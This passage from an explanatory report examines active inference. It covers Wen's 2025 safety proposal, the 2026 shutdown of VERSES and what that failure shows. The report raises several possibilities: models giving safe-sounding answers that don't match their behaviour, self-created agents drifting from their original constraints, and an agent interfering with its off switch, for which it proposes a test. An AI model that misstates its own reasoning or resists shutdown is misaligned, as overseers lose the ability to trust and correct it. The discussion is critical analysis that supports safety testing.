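The framework's transparency depends on whether the written beliefs and goals drive the agent. A person can read them, but a neural network turns them into actions. Wen sees this danger in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles, and warns that models may learn to produce "safe-sounding" responses that don't reflect their behaviour. According to Wen, active inference offers stronger theoretical guarantees because it rests on variational principles. But the variational bound relates free energy to surprise, and the paper has no theorem relating either to harm.

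Goals could also change as the system develops. The designers would put unalterable safety constraints in the agents' prompts at the start. Later, if prediction errors persist, a high-level agent would create new agents with different beliefs and preferences to escape a failing strategy. Wen doesn't explain how the system would keep the new preferences consistent with the original constraints. A model can also violate a constraint that is written in its prompt.

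Wen would add safety tests to ARC. The test for drift from the original constraints would be the most informative, because it checks for a specific failure that the design makes possible. Another test would score how closely an agent's reasoning resembles a person's, but this could mislead because reasoning can sound human without accurately describing how the agent reached its decision.

The 2025 paper is conceptual and reports no results from these tests. Wen warns that reasoning in language may take too much computation, that coordinating many specialised agents may become a bottleneck, and that real-world pressures could make the system behave dangerously. Readable goals also help attackers, who could manipulate the system's preferences or extract private information from its beliefs. Wen suggests access controls and encryption, which would protect the system but also restrict who could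 inspect it.

### What VERSES sold and how it ended

VERSES's main product was Genius, a platform for making predictions and decisions under uncertainty in particular fields. By 2026 it was selling Genius mainly to the financial industry. In April, VERSES (2026) described its work for a customer it identified only as a major global investment firm. The firm began working with VERSES in early 2025, bought an enterprise licence for Genius that June and extended the relationship in September. VERSES built an active inference model of financial markets to help the firm decide how to divide its money among assets. In April 2026, more than a year after they began working together, the two companies extended a consulting arrangement so that the firm's staff could "further assess the effectiveness" of the models.

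By then the company was short of money. On 16 January 2026, VERSES (2026) announced that it would cut its workforce by about half, including some people it had already furloughed, and that some executives would defer their salaries. It said it wanted to concentrate on its core market and reduce costs.

On 10 February the founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, resigned from their posts and from the board. VERSES's *David T. Scott Appointed Interim CEO, Succeeding Gabriel René* (2026) attributes the resignations to personal reasons. The chief accounting officer also left. Scott, who had worked at Amazon Web Services and Twitter, said the company would now turn its research into commercial products and seek revenue in the near term, starting with financial services. This plan was much narrower than the planetary network of people and machines described in the white paper.

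The end came on 18 June. OCRI's *Suspension de la négociation par l'Organisme canadien de réglementation des investissements* (2026) records that Canada's investment regulator halted trading in the company's shares at 15:34, pending news. Less than two hours later, VERSES (2026) announced that it would stop all AI research and development and look for other business opportunities. The board gave four reasons:

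- the company's limited capital
- conditions in the capital markets
- the state of its product development
- the time it would take to reach commercialisation and revenue

Scott said that VERSES already faced "extreme liquidity constraints" when he took over. Over the following four months, the company tried to raise money, merge with another company or sell assets, but failed to close a deal. It ended its relationship with the investment firm eight weeks after announcing the extension.

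The president, James Hendrickson, and the chief technology officer, Hari Thiruvengada, resigned over disagreements with the board, including over earned wages that some employees had not been paid. Friston, the chief science officer, also resigned, but the announcement gives no separate reason for his departure.

In July, VERSES (2026) reported that its chief financial officer and Scott had resigned at the end of June. It now described itself as having "previously developed" intelligent systems. It was still looking for financing or a transaction, and warned that it might not find one that would let it keep operating. Some of its technology can remain available if the company closes, because the code for AXIOM and the Gameworld benchmark is public and the standards work belongs to the IEEE.

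### What a business failure can show about the method

VERSES's closure is weak evidence against active inference, because a sound method could have failed commercially if the company spent too fast, chose the wrong market or tried to raise money at a bad time. The agents' scores on Gold and Hunt don't depend on whether VERSES was profitable.

The failure of VERSES counts against the company's claims about how mature its technology was. Two of the board's four reasons, the state of the product and the time to revenue, concern how far the technology was from being useful to customers. In 2023 VERSES had told OpenAI that its breakthrough allowed people to deploy agents at scale, with better performance from much less data. If that had been true in a wide range of practical tasks, more customers would probably have wanted the technology by 2026. The failure is weaker evidence about what active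 inference could achieve with more time, and an outsider can't tell from the announcements how much of the trouble with the product came from the method and how much from the engineering or management.

Other companies have worked on active inference, including Stanhope AI, co-founded in London by the neuroscientist Rosalyn Moran, and Noumenal Labs, co-founded by Maxwell Ramstead, one of the white paper's lead authors. Their claims need separate tests, because VERSES's finances don't show how well these companies' agents perform.

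The closure doesn't show whether the safety claims are true, because VERSES never ran a test that could have proved them false. Such a test needn't involve a general AI or VERSES. Researchers at another laboratory could give a small agent a homeostatic goal and an off switch, let it learn that people sometimes use the switch, and count how often it interferes. They could then compare it with an ordinary reward maximiser that has the same world model.
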